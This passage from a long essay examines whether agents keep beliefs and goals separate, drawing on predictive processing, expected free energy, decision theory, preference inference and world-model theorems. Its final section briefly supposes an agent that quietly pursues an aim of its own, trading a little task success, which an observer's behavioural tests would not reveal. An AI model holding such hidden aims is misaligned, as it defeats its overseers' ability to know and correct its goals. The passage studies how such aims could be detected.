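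This does account for why people leave the room, but Sun and Firestone object that it could explain anything. For example, one could say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still. They compare it to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that if "reinforcing" can apply to whatever people do, it doesn't explain why they do it.

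Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied in *Controlled Optimism* (2020) that there are principled reasons for the predictions to be optimistic. A body that kept predicting adequate blood sugar during a famine would keep looking for food. They also argued that the theory is testable, because once we specify an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations, everything it does must follow from reducing long-term prediction error.

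In a rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone added a drip and a thermostat to the dark room to meet every bodily need. People would presumably still leave. A defender can say that people also predict seeing friends and going for walks. But an ascetic might instead predict a day of solitary meditation, and the only apparent reason to call both predictions optimistic is that each person wants what they predict. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* defends the general approach but also rejects the label "optimistic", since an agent that preferred dark rooms would enter them because it expected to be there.

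I don't think the dark room problem refutes the theory, because a person's model can include an expectation of light and company. But it does show how little "prediction" explains by itself. To work out what someone will do, we still need to know which predictions they will act to fulfil, and those predictions look much like desires.

Sun and Firestone's other example is harder to answer. You are going out tonight and predict that you will drink too much, so you take less cash and ask your friends to keep an eye on you. If predictions fulfil themselves, this one should make you drink more. Van de Cruys and colleagues' general account suggests that it need not, because the predictions that move the body are precise predictions of bodily sensations, and this one need not be one of them. But then some predictions drive action and others only inform it, which is the difference between desire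 and belief that the theory was supposed to remove.

### Klein's dilemma

Klein (2021), in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding*, argued that predictive coding can't explain both how people act and how they learn to want different things. The challenge is named after the philosopher David Hume because it assumes that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act. The philosopher David Lewis expressed the underlying idea as "Any values can go with any credences", meaning that no set of beliefs forces a person to have particular desires.

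Suppose that I drink because I predict "when I am thirsty, I drink water". The argument then runs as follows:

1. The prediction must resist revision. Otherwise I could remove the error more easily by expecting to stay thirsty than by finding a tap.
2. I learn that the water is contaminated. I should now stop predicting that I will drink it.
3. So the prediction must be open to revision as well.

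One could build an exception into the prediction, such as "unless the water is contaminated". But people also refuse water during a religious fast or a hunger strike, and nobody is born knowing about either. The list of exceptions would have no clear end, and I couldn't learn them by ordinary updating on evidence. If the prediction responded to evidence in general, a long thirsty walk without water would count against it, and I would become less inclined to drink just when I most needed to.

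If my beliefs and desires are separate, I can adjust more easily. I keep my beliefs about where the tap is and what thirst feels like, add the belief that the tap water would make me ill, and now prefer a bottle from the shop.

Clark replies in *Beyond desire?* (2020) that desires are webs of prior beliefs that shape a person's predictions, some of which can bring about action. A single construct serves as both belief and desire, but not always to the same degree. Van de Cruys and colleagues call a state's direction of fit a "constant negotiation" that depends on how much precision each prediction has at the time. In a hunger striker, political expectations temporarily have more precision than the expectation of a full stomach. A child's view of herself as a maths whiz may first act as a goal, leading her to practise, but after enough poor marks she may revise it as she would a belief.

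On this view, the prediction that I will drink does not always have to resist contrary evidence. It can lose precision when I hear about the contamination and regain it when the supply is safe. This answers the dilemma as stated but leaves open what adjusts the precision. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024), warn against saying that the person adjusts it as they see fit, since that would reintroduce desire under another name.

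Alternatively, evidence alone could set it. But the news is evidence about the water, and it makes my drinking less likely only because I would rather not be ill, so the explanation seems to rely on a preference it hasn't yet accounted for. A defender can reply that staying healthy is a still deeper prediction. That could work for illness, but it works less well for the hunger striker, who is giving up health for something else.

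Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, propose that some predictions, which they call first priors, take priority over the rest, and that a person's feelings help set how much precision the others get in a given situation. The person then experiences the surroundings as a field of inviting affordances, as when a chair looks inviting after a long walk. This makes the theory more plausible as psychology, but it also means that feelings make some outcomes matter more than others, and a critic could say that this is what a desire does.

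### Can one state do both jobs at once?

Yon and colleagues have a different objection, about timing. In the weighted average, giving a prediction nine times the weight of the evidence is the same as giving the evidence a ninth of the weight of the prediction. So while a prediction is weighted heavily enough to drive action, it is a poor guide to how things are. If my hand is hanging at my side and I want a mug in it, one state can't represent both the hand's actual position and the position I want.

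The theory's usual answer is that the brain turns down the signals from a moving limb until the movement is complete. But people can correct a reach midway if something unexpectedly disturbs it, which requires information about where the hand is now.

Yon and colleagues also point to addiction, in which people can feel compelled to take a drug they expect not to enjoy. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have strong urges to perform actions they believe will have no effect. Both conditions are hard to describe without distinguishing what someone expects from what drives them.

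These examples count against having one state for both jobs, but not against having one *kind* of state for both. A brain could contain a prediction that the hand is holding the mug, another that the hand is halfway there, and different rules for what to do when each turns out wrong. The planning robot in the flat stored both its world model P and its goal U as lists of numbers, and the two were still separable. Yon and colleagues allow for something similar, since they accept that some levels of the hierarchy may not distinguish belief from desire, provided others do.

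Klein (2020), in a letter titled *Predictive Processing*, argues that relying on errors has drawbacks, although defenders often cite the theory's simplicity as a reason to accept it. Suppose you open your front door and find an elephant in the living room. If the error signal indicates only that the current guess is wrong, the higher areas may need many more guesses to arrive at "elephant". If the signal describes the whole difference between the guess and the elephant, it takes as much capacity as a description of the elephant. Either problem could be fatal if the animal were a lion. Klein accepts that the trade-off is sometimes worthwhile, as in some kinds of motor control, but defenders of a theory of the whole mind can't assume that it always is.

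### Scoring policies by expected free energy

In 2015, Friston and colleagues introduced a different account of choice. The agent considers several policies and scores each by the outcomes it expects, instead of predicting that it is already warm. In this literature, a policy is usually a possible course of action, such as walking to the stove, rather than a complete rule for every situation.

The score is called expected free energy. Free energy is a quantity that a brain could calculate and that is never smaller than surprise, so keeping it low also keeps surprise low. Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, compare several ways of writing the expected version. The most useful one here is:

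G = − (expected information gain) − (expected log preference)

The agent favours policies with a low G. The two parts work as follows:

- **Information gain** measures how much the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs about the hidden state of the world. It is never negative, so the minus sign means that learning more lowers the score.
- **Log preference** is the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 that says how strongly the agent prefers an outcome. The logarithm of 1 is 0, and logarithms of smaller numbers are negative, so the minus sign turns an unwanted outcome into a large positive cost.

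The agent calculates the expected log preference by multiplying the log preference for each outcome by the probability of that outcome and adding up the results. The calculation therefore uses two probability distributions, which Champion and colleagues call the forecast (what the agent thinks will happen) and the target (what it wants to happen).

Suppose an agent is in the cold corner of a room with a stove. It assigns preference probabilities of 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold, so the penalties are −ln(0.9) = 0.105 for warmth and −ln(0.1) = 2.303 for cold. Draughts make the warmth of each place vary randomly, but the agent knows where it is and where it would end up if it moved. It would therefore learn nothing about the hidden state from feeling warm or cold, and the information gain is 0.

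| Policy | Chance of warmth | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the corner | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.105 + 0.9 × 2.303 | 2.08 |
| Walk to the stove | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.105 + 0.2 × 2.303 | 0.54 |

Walking has the lower score, so the agent favours it. In the version Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues set out in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024), the probability of a course of action falls exponentially as its score rises. With these two options, the agent would walk to the stove about 82% of the time.

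The agent believes it is cold, forecasts that it will probably stay cold in the corner, and prefers warmth, all without having to pretend that it is warm. It also passes the two-way test. If an engineer reverses the preference to 0.1 for warmth and 0.9 for cold, staying scores 0.33 and walking scores 1.86. The agent now tends to stay, although its forecasts haven't changed. If the stove goes out instead, the forecast for walking drops to a 0.1 chance of warmth and both policies score 2.08, so the agent no longer has a reason to walk, even though it still prefers warmth.

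When there is no information to gain, this is the planning robot's calculation with U replaced by a log preference. Da Costa and colleagues note that maximising expected log preference is equivalent to maximising expected utility.

Information gain gives the agent a reason to look that the robot lacked. Suppose the room has two stoves, only one is lit, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the lit one. It can look up from its corner to see which. Settling a question with two equally likely answers is worth ln(2) = 0.69, so if the agent doesn't care which answer it gets, staying and looking scores 2.08 − 0.69 = 1.39. Lower scores are better, so this beats staying without looking, even though looking doesn't make the agent any warmer.

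Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), use this to answer the dark room problem. An agent that wants to avoid surprises in the long run has to be curious now, so it will leave the room even if that increases its errors for a while. Sun and Firestone replied that people also do things that do little to improve their future predictions. They reread favourite poems, and a terminally ill person may take a trip they have always dreamed of. The formula can cover these cases through its preference term, but then the explanation is that people want to read the poem and take the trip.

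### Two theories under one name

Junker and colleagues argue that optimistic predictions and expected free energy belong to two different theories, which writers on both sides had treated as one. The optimistic prediction theory has one type of state, and it needs some predictions to resist contrary evidence and often be false. The expected free energy theory has some states that work like beliefs and others that work like desires.

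Their evidence comes from how researchers program these agents. Standard versions keep three tables:

- **A** gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state.
- **B** gives the probability of moving from one state to another under each policy.
- **C** gives the preferred outcomes.

An agent might prefer seeing red but live in a place where everything is blue. As it explores, it updates A until it expects to see blue everywhere. C stays the same, so the agent still prefers red. A and C differ as Anscombe's shopper and detective do, in what gets corrected after a mismatch.

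Friston and others often describe the preferences as beliefs. A 2022 textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston describes a preference for a course of action as a belief about what the agent expects to do and encounter. Junker and colleagues respond that "belief" is a technical term here for any probability distribution, and that a distribution's place in the program determines whether it tracks the world or sets a target. I find this convincing, because U still sets a target after it is renamed as the logarithm of a probability, even though its units change.

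Junker and colleagues' case against the optimistic theory is less convincing when they discuss choices between equally attractive options. They describe a donkey midway between two equally attractive bales of hay, and say that a mind with only predictions could not choose if both predictions were equally precise. A reviewer suggested that random noise in the brain would settle the choice. They answer that the options would then no longer be equal, but noise could also be how a brain chooses between options that remain equal. Some philosophers also think that beliefs and desires can't break such a tie either, and that people need separate intentions to do it.

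Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, divide active inference models by what they explain. Models of motor control need not contain anything we would ordinarily call a desire. Models of decisions contain states that we would call desires, although the word doesn't appear in the mathematics. They identify terms for what an agent desires and how strongly, and they simulate an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons. Their approach also separates wanting information from wanting reward, which everyday talk of desire tends to lump together.

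In the stove example, the agent desires warmth, and the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1 gives the strength of that desire. If the ratio were 0.6 to 0.4, staying would score 0.88 and walking 0.59. The agent would then walk only about 57% of the time, even with the same beliefs about the stove.

Both kinds of model could be true of the same person. A preference for warmth might select the walk to the stove, and predictions of bodily sensations, held fixed against contrary evidence, might then move the legs. These predictions would be fused states, but the goal would come from elsewhere, as D.F.'s did when she posted the card.

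### Does a deeper principle rule out desires?

Some defenders of predictive processing think the free energy principle rules out desires as real parts of the mind. The principle is Friston's claim that anything that persists will appear to model and predict its surroundings. Friston has described the resulting picture as a desert landscape, without goals or rewards as such.

Junker and colleagues distinguish two readings of the free energy principle. On the first, it describes the mechanism that keeps a living thing going, and if every such mechanism left no room for desires, there would be none. On the second, it means only that we can describe anything that persists *as if* it reduced free energy. The second reading applies to oil drops as well as people, so we can't use it to work out what parts a person's mind has. For example, a thermostat and a planning robot might both keep a room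 at 20 degrees, and a description that fits both wouldn't show that only the robot has a separate goal.

The second reading seems safer, because the first needs an argument that the mechanism excludes desires, and standard programs that store preferences in a separate table are counterexamples. Klein had already suggested that the principle might avoid the dark-room problem only by becoming a highly idealised model that is not literally true.

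### How separate are the preferences?

The preferences have their own table, but they could still depend on the agent's beliefs because of how it learns them. Noor Sajid and colleagues proposed in 2021 that an agent could learn its preferences the same way it learns about the world, by counting, so that the outcomes it observes most often become the ones it prefers.

Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. At first it orders at random and keeps a tally. By chance it has spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, so it starts to order spaghetti more, which raises the tally. Eventually it eats nothing else. It has not compared how the dishes taste, whereas people can often tell from a single bite whether they like something. In Sajid and colleagues' simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to prefer the obstacles.

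An engineer could edit this agent's C by hand and leave A and B alone, but the agent still fails the two-way test because its own experience pushes its expectations and preferences in the same direction. It will tend to want whatever it has come to expect. To expect blue and want red, it would need a different rule for learning what it wants. Junker and colleagues conclude that the preference theory should borrow such a rule from another framework, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The theory would then no longer explain everything by one kind of updating.

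Champion and colleagues raise a technical difficulty with some derivations of expected free energy. These derivations need preferences about hidden states as well as observations, and they assume that states produce observations in the same way in the target as in the forecast, so the agent can't have just any preference about what it observes.

The stove example breaks this rule. The agent feels warm 10% of the time in the corner and 80% of the time by the stove, but its target is to feel warm 90% of the time. Let x be the share of its time that it would have to spend by the stove:

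0.8x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.9

The solution is x = 1.14, so the agent would need to spend 114% of its time there. Champion and colleagues' own example has two states and a sense that is right 60% of the time. A preference of 0.8 to 0.2 between the two observations then requires the states to have probabilities of 2 and −1, which is impossible.

Da Costa and colleagues make the same assumption when they require an agent's prediction model and preference model to agree on the parts they share. An agent's beliefs then restrict what it can consistently want. If it learned that the stove kept people warm 95% of the time, a target of 90% would become possible.

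This qualifies but doesn't overturn Junker and colleagues' claim that the preferences are independent of beliefs about the world. The stove agent could still rank its two policies, because its formula needed only preferences about feeling warm or cold. Champion and colleagues accept that programs with preferences about observations alone, or about states alone, work as planners. The difficulty arises in the derivations that connect the two kinds of preference, and would also arise in a more complex agent that used both at once.

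## What can behaviour prove about separate beliefs and goals?

An active inference program stores its preferences in a table that anyone with the source code can read. We have no such table for a rat or a person, and the numbers inside a trained neural network aren't labelled as beliefs or preferences. Often the only evidence is what a creature or machine does, so it matters whether choices alone can reveal what it believes and what it wants.

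### The same bets from different beliefs

Suppose Ana can have one of two tickets. One pays £10 if tomorrow is dry and the other pays £10 if it rains, and she doesn't mind which she gets. The natural conclusion is that she thinks dry and wet weather are equally likely. If each pound is worth 1 to her in either weather, the tickets score the same:

- Dry: 0.5 × 1 × 10 = 5
- Rain: 0.5 × 1 × 10 = 5

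But perhaps she is 80% sure that it will be dry, and money is worth four times as much to her in the rain because she will need taxis. If a pound is worth 0.625 to her on a dry day and 2.5 on a wet one, the scores don't change:

- Dry: 0.8 × 0.625 × 10 = 5
- Rain: 0.2 × 2.5 × 10 = 5

Offering her more tickets wouldn't show which account is right. For example, a ticket that pays £12 if it is dry and £6 if it rains scores 9 on both. Her choices depend only on the probability of each kind of weather multiplied by the value of a pound in that weather, and both accounts put that product at 0.5 for dry weather and for rain.

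*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) gives the general recipe. The new probabilities can be any set that gives no possible state a probability of zero. The new utility in each state is the old utility times the ratio of the old probability to the new one. For Ana, the multipliers are 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5.

### What Savage assumed

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage seemed to have solved this problem. He showed that if someone's preferences between bets obey certain axioms, they choose as if maximising expected utility, and only one set of probabilities fits their choices. Many economists and philosophers took this as a way to measure beliefs by observing behaviour.

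Two of Savage's axioms limit how much the value of an outcome can depend on the state of the world. One requires that if you prefer one outcome to another, you prefer it in every state. This rules out preferring an umbrella to an ice cream if it rains but the ice cream if it is dry. The other requires that changing the prize doesn't change which event you would rather bet on. Ana obeys both axioms on either account of her beliefs, because she prefers more money to less in any weather and would still be indifferent between the tickets if they paid £100.

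Savage gets a single set of probabilities from his axioms only by also assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. The axioms don't imply this assumption, and no choice between bets could confirm it. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* therefore concludes that even if a person's beliefs really are probabilities and their choices obey every axiom, nobody can test whether Savage's probabilities are those beliefs.

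Even when the outcomes are sums of money, whether the assumption holds can depend on the currency. Baccelli recounts an example of this kind from Schervish and others. Suppose a florin will be worth one crown if a peace summit succeeds and two crowns if it fails, and Ben is indifferent between getting 10 florins if it succeeds and 10 florins if it fails. An economist who counts in florins concludes that Ben gives success a probability of 1/2. An economist who counts in crowns sees the same choice as 10 crowns on success or 20 crowns on failure, and concludes that the probability is 2/3. Each assumes that their own currency is worth the same to Ben whether the summit succeeds or fails.

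Choices can reveal more if the person has some control over which state occurs. Suppose Ana has a ticket that pays £10 in any weather, and someone offers to seed the clouds and raise the chance of rain by 0.1. If money is worth the same to her in any weather, she has no reason to accept. If it is worth four times as much in the rain, £10 has a utility of 25 on a wet day and 6.25 on a dry one, so the offer is worth 0.1 × 18.75, or about 1.9, and she should be willing to pay for it. But her choice is evidence about her beliefs only if she has no other reason to care about rain and agrees that seeding raises the chance of it by 0.1.

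Baccelli argues that this kind of influence is not the only way to identify beliefs from choices, because the problem is less severe for people whose choices depart from expected utility in certain ways. He reports that decision theorists have generally thought it was the only way.

### Trading probability against value

Richard Jeffrey developed a theory of decision, with mathematics by Ethan Bolker, in which probability and utility are even more closely linked. Savage distinguished states of the world from outcomes and acts, but in Jeffrey's theory any event, including the agent's own acts, can have both a probability and a value. Schwarz explains in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that the value of an event is the average value of the ways it could come about, weighted by how likely each is. If you learn that the better way is more likely than you thought, the event becomes more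 desirable.

Demski, in *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex*, illustrates the result with a traveller at a fork, who is in one of two equally likely worlds. In one, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In the other, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a pleasant village. The traveller also assigns a probability of 0.5 to choosing each path.

Now replace each event's probability P and value V as follows:

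new P = P × (1 + V/2)

new V = V / (1 + V/2)

| Event | P | V | New P | New V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, to the golden city | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Right, to the bandits | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Left, to the swamp | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.67 |
| Right, to the village | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |

With the original numbers, going left has an average value of 0.25 and going right has an average value of −0.25. With the new numbers, the averages are 0.22 and −0.29. The traveller goes left either way, and would also rank every other pair of events in the same order, because any event that had a higher value than another under the original numbers still does under the new ones.

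But the two travellers' beliefs differ. The original traveller thinks the choice of path has nothing to do with which world this is. The new one thinks the golden city exists with probability 0.67 after turning left but only 0.29 after turning right, as if the choice were evidence about the world. The new traveller also considers the bandits twice as bad, and this larger difference in value makes up for the difference in beliefs. Demski, who credits the idea to Vladimir Nesov and Scott Garrabrant, rotates a graph of the events instead.

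Several readers of Demski's post were unconvinced. One asked what rule an agent would use to assign probabilities to its own actions, and how those actions could be correlated with hidden facts. Another pointed out that if the traveller thinks the path and the world are unrelated, that belief constrains the probabilities. Demski agreed that the correlation is weird, but replied that it follows from Jeffrey's axioms and that it is "cheating" for axioms such as Savage's to rule it out. The second objection identifies something that would settle the traveller's beliefs, but we couldn't learn it from the traveller's preferences.

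Probabilities can be traded against values only within limits, because no probability may become negative. If the traveller could also meet with a disaster worth −3, the factor 1 + V/2 would be −0.5, which would rule out the replacement above. Demski notes that the probabilities are unique only if some events are arbitrarily good and others arbitrarily bad. Jessica Taylor has used the interchangeability of probabilities and values to argue against treating an agent's intelligence and goals as independent.

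This ambiguity is not evidence for fused states. The planning robot in the flat kept its world model P and its goal U in separate tables. Someone who only watched its choices would still face the same ambiguity, although the engineer who built it could read both tables.

### Agents that may plan badly

People often choose badly by their own standards, though we have so far assumed that they choose well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn about the goals of someone who might reason badly. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers the rewards that would explain the behaviour. They assumed that the observer knows how the surroundings respond to each action and what the person would do in every situation.

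They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which is whatever turns a reward function into a policy. The observer knows the policy and has to work backwards. Suppose it sees a robot in the hall turn left towards the kitchen. At least four explanations fit:

- The robot wants to be in the kitchen and plans well.
- It wants to avoid the kitchen and plans perversely, always choosing the worst action for its goal.
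- It wants nothing, and its planner produces "go left" for any goal.
- It wants to turn left in the hall for its own sake, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so behaviour alone can't rule out any goal.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and found that this doesn't help choose between them. Suppose a person's policy takes 1,000 lines to write down. Any explanation must take at least about that many, because running it would produce the policy. The explanation that the person wants nothing takes only one or two lines more than the policy, so it is close to the shortest possible. And any sensible explanation has a reversed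 version that fits equally well and is only two minus signs longer, one in front of the rewards and one in front of the planner.

They also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is longer than the silly ones because it has to specify the size of every human bias. For example, seeing an irrelevant number first can affect how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The whole result assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which a single symbol stood for the sensible explanation.

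Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasoning well. People must share some of these, since they often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Adams and Dickinson's experiments with spoiled food also relied on one, that illness made their rats dislike the pellets. Nobody believes that the rats still liked the pellets and had started to act against that preference, but the number of lever presses doesn't rule it out.

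### Telling the agent its goal

In all these cases, the observer has to infer beliefs and goals from the same choices. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, avoid this problem by considering an agent that is given its goal as an input. As they put it, planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. They instead derive a world model from a policy and the goals it is given.

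Their theorem rests on three assumptions:

- **The environment.** It has a finite number of situations and its rules don't change. The agent can see which situation it is in, has at least two actions, and can get from any situation to any other.
- **The agent.** It is a policy that maps a goal and the history so far to an action, and it always responds in the same way to the same goal and history.
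- **Competence.** For every goal up to some depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The number δ is the failure rate.

A goal's depth is the number of subgoals the agent has to achieve in sequence. "Go to the kitchen, then the bedroom, then the hall" has depth 3. Goals can also include alternatives, as in "either fix the machine or find an engineer". The theorem doesn't assume that the agent plans, has consistent preferences, or has any particular internal design.

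An observer can extract the robot's model by giving it either-or goals. In the flat, the left door opens nine times in ten. Suppose the observer doesn't know this but can set the robot's goals. The observer asks it to try the door ten times, coming back to the hall after each success, and offers two ways to meet the goal. The robot can switch on a lamp and then get through at most 8 times, or leave the lamp off and get through more than 8 times. It has to choose before its first attempt.

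With this door, the chance of getting through at most 8 times is 26% and the chance of more than 8 is 74%, so a competent robot leaves the lamp off. When the observer raises the dividing line to 9, the chances become 65% and 35%, so the robot switches on the lamp. Its choice changed between 8 and 9, so the most typical result must be 9 successes out of 10, and the observer estimates that the door opens about 90% of the time. Repeating this for every action in every situation gives the whole world model.

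The competence assumption rules out other explanations of the robot's choices, as normative assumptions did for Armstrong and Mindermann. Suppose that, unknown to the observer, the robot valued success with the lamp on four times as much as success with it off. It would choose the lamp when the line was at 8, and the observer would underestimate the door. But the robot would then succeed 26% of the time when it could have succeeded 74% of the time. A robot with a low failure rate can't do that, so the observer can tell that its choices reflect how the door behaves.

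This is also why the robot has to be able to return to the hall. If the door locked behind it, it could try only once, and one attempt wouldn't be enough to distinguish a good door from a fairly good one.

### How accurate the model must be

If P is the true probability of some transition, such as the door opening, and n is the greatest depth at which the agent is competent, the error in the extracted probability is at most

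√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the bound falls with depth as follows:

| Goal depth | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 11 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 |

The bound at depth 2 is useless, because a constant guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. At depth 101, the agent's choices determine the probability fairly well.

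Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if it maintains that rate up to depth 901, the bound is again 0.07.

Rare events are an exception. For a fault that occurs one time in 100, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the fault's probability of 0.01. The agent could behave as if the fault never happened and still meet the competence assumption.

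Real agents seldom fail at the same rate on every goal, so Richens and colleagues also tested agents that broke this assumption. They trained the agents on records of random wandering in a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals. A simplified version of the extraction procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

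### Why agents with only immediate goals escape

An agent that has to achieve its goal with its next action doesn't need a world model. Suppose a robot only has goals like "be in the kitchen after your next move". If going right never leads to the kitchen, going left is the best choice whether the door there opens nine times in ten or one time in ten. The robot needs to know which action is best but not how good it is. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that is perfect at all such goals place no useful limit on the transition probabilities.

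Longer-term goals are different because the agent must weigh courses of action against each other. An agent deciding whether to attempt a difficult repair or look for an engineer must consider how likely each step is to work.

Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks's case against world models, but it doesn't contradict what his robots did, because it applies to agents that can pursue many multi-step goals on request and his robot Herbert did only one task.

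### Random choices and hidden situations

The original theorem covers only agents that never choose at random and can always see which situation they are in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

An agent that chooses at random reveals less through its behaviour. For such an agent, the proof requires a failure rate below 0.5, because an agent allowed to fail half the time could toss a coin at every either-or goal and reveal nothing. The error bound is also looser. For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, it is 0.12 at depth 101, compared with 0.07 for an agent that never randomises.

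The extension to agents that can't see everything is stranger, because it holds even if every situation looks the same to the agent. If the robot were blindfolded and wandered at random for long enough, it would try the left door from the hall as many times as the goal requires, without knowing when it had done so. Its only intelligent decision would be the one about the lamp, and for that it would need to know how often the door opens.

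Cifuentes points out that this result depends on stating the goals in terms of where the robot really is, which lets it achieve a goal without realising. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, and everything looked the same to it, it could be a perfect agent while knowing nothing about the door. The result might also fail if the robot had to hurry, because random wandering would no longer be its best strategy.

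Cifuentes also shows that simpler questions are enough. "More than 5 times out of 10" covers hundreds of possible sequences of successes and failures. In the new method, the robot chooses between just two sequences, such as getting through r times in a row or failing once. With the nine-in-ten door, the probability of 21 successes in a row is 0.109, above the 0.1 chance of a single failure, while the probability of 22 in a row is 0.098, below it. A perfect agent therefore changes its choice between 21 and 22, and that change alone places the door's probability between 0.897 and 0.901.

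### What an agent must remember

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) examined an agent's memory rather than its choices. They considered agents that work in several environments without being told which one they are in. If two environments look the same at some point but call for different actions there, an agent that does well in both must have something different in its memory in each.

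The test environment is a corridor that ends in a fork. In one version, the actions "up" and "down" move the agent in those directions, and in the other they are swapped. The agent knows which end it should reach but not which version it is in, so it has to try a direction and remember what happened. An agent with no memory reached the right end 19% of the time, which is worse than the 50% it would have got by always choosing the same arm of the fork. Agents with a memory reached it between 75% and 88% of the time.

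The researchers also trained a simple decoder to tell from each agent's internal state which version the agent was in. On the first visit to the fork, the decoder did no better than chance. On later visits, it was right at least 97% of the time for the agents with a memory but remained at chance for the agent without one.

The agents could have stored this information in a fused form, such as "press down to reach the top", which would distinguish the two versions just as well as a memory that the controls are swapped. Yamin and colleagues say that having different memories isn't enough to let anyone recover how the environment works, so they add the condition that the memory contains enough information to estimate the value of each action for a range of test goals. In their experiment, a second decoder used the agents' memory to predict the next position at the fork. Its error rate was 17%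 for the most predictable agent, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common position.

### Agents competent only in places

Under the theorem, an agent with a high failure rate can still have an accurate model if the goals are deep enough. However, *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an imperfect agent can't keep a fixed failure rate at every depth, at least if it never randomises and bases its actions only on the current situation and the goal. Its failure rate tends to rise with depth because small errors compound. If an agent does each step of a task 99% as well as possible, it does 100 steps about 37% as well as possible and 500 steps less than 1% as well.

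Lu and colleagues therefore ask what an agent must know about one transition at a time. They use goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition alone, such as the ones about the left door. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is δ, and δ is below 0.5, the error for that transition is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 100, the bound is about 0.04. Its second part doesn't depend on depth, so the bound never falls below 0.03 unless the agent's failure rate drops.

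To certify a transition this way, the observer needs to know its true probability, or have a good estimate of it, because the procedure checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with that value. This makes it more useful for auditing an agent in an environment the auditor already understands, such as a simulator, than for learning about the world from the agent.

The researchers tried the check on an agent in a maze with 625 situations. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, the agent collected the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agent often got stuck in loops. This agent planned with an explicit model that the researchers had built from its experience. The experiment therefore shows that the check can find the reliable parts of a model, but not that an agent without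 an explicit model would have acquired one.

When an agent performs badly, its behaviour again fits more than one explanation. Lu and colleagues prove that one can construct a false world model in which the same behaviour looks competent. Suppose the robot keeps going to the bedroom when asked for the kitchen. It may have an accurate model but plan badly, or it may plan well using a model that swaps the two rooms.

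### Information in a policy and a separate model

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent stores the model separately from anything else.

Two robots can respond identically to every goal but work differently inside. The first stores the number 0.9 for the left door and calculates what to do. The second has a table that lists an action for each goal and history. Its entries for the ten-attempt goals are "lamp off" for every dividing line from 0 to 8 and "lamp on" for 9. The theorem applies to both robots, and an observer can extract 0.9 from either. But the second robot doesn't store that number, so the observer works it out from where the table's entries change.

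Suppose the door gets stiffer and opens only half the time. An engineer can correct the first robot by changing 0.9 to 0.5. In the second robot, she has to change the entries for 5, 6, 7 and 8 to "lamp on", then find and correct every entry that depended on the door under every other goal. She has to do this because the second robot's information about the door is mixed with instructions about what to do.

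The goal half of the two-way test can't distinguish these robots. Both take their goal as an input, as Toto took its destination, so anyone can change the goal without changing the rest of the robot. That separation is an assumption of the theorem, so it can't also be evidence for the theorem.

An agent that follows instructions well may have other aims too. A failure rate of 0.1 allows the robot to give up a tenth of its success on every goal to pursue something else. Even a perfect robot could break ties in favour of an aim of its own, for instance by always taking the route past a window when two routes are equally good. An observer could extract its world model without learning whether it has such an aim, or where in the robot it is. To find out, someone would have to look inside the robot, change a part, and see what else changed.

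## Do the world models of trained agents carry their training goals?

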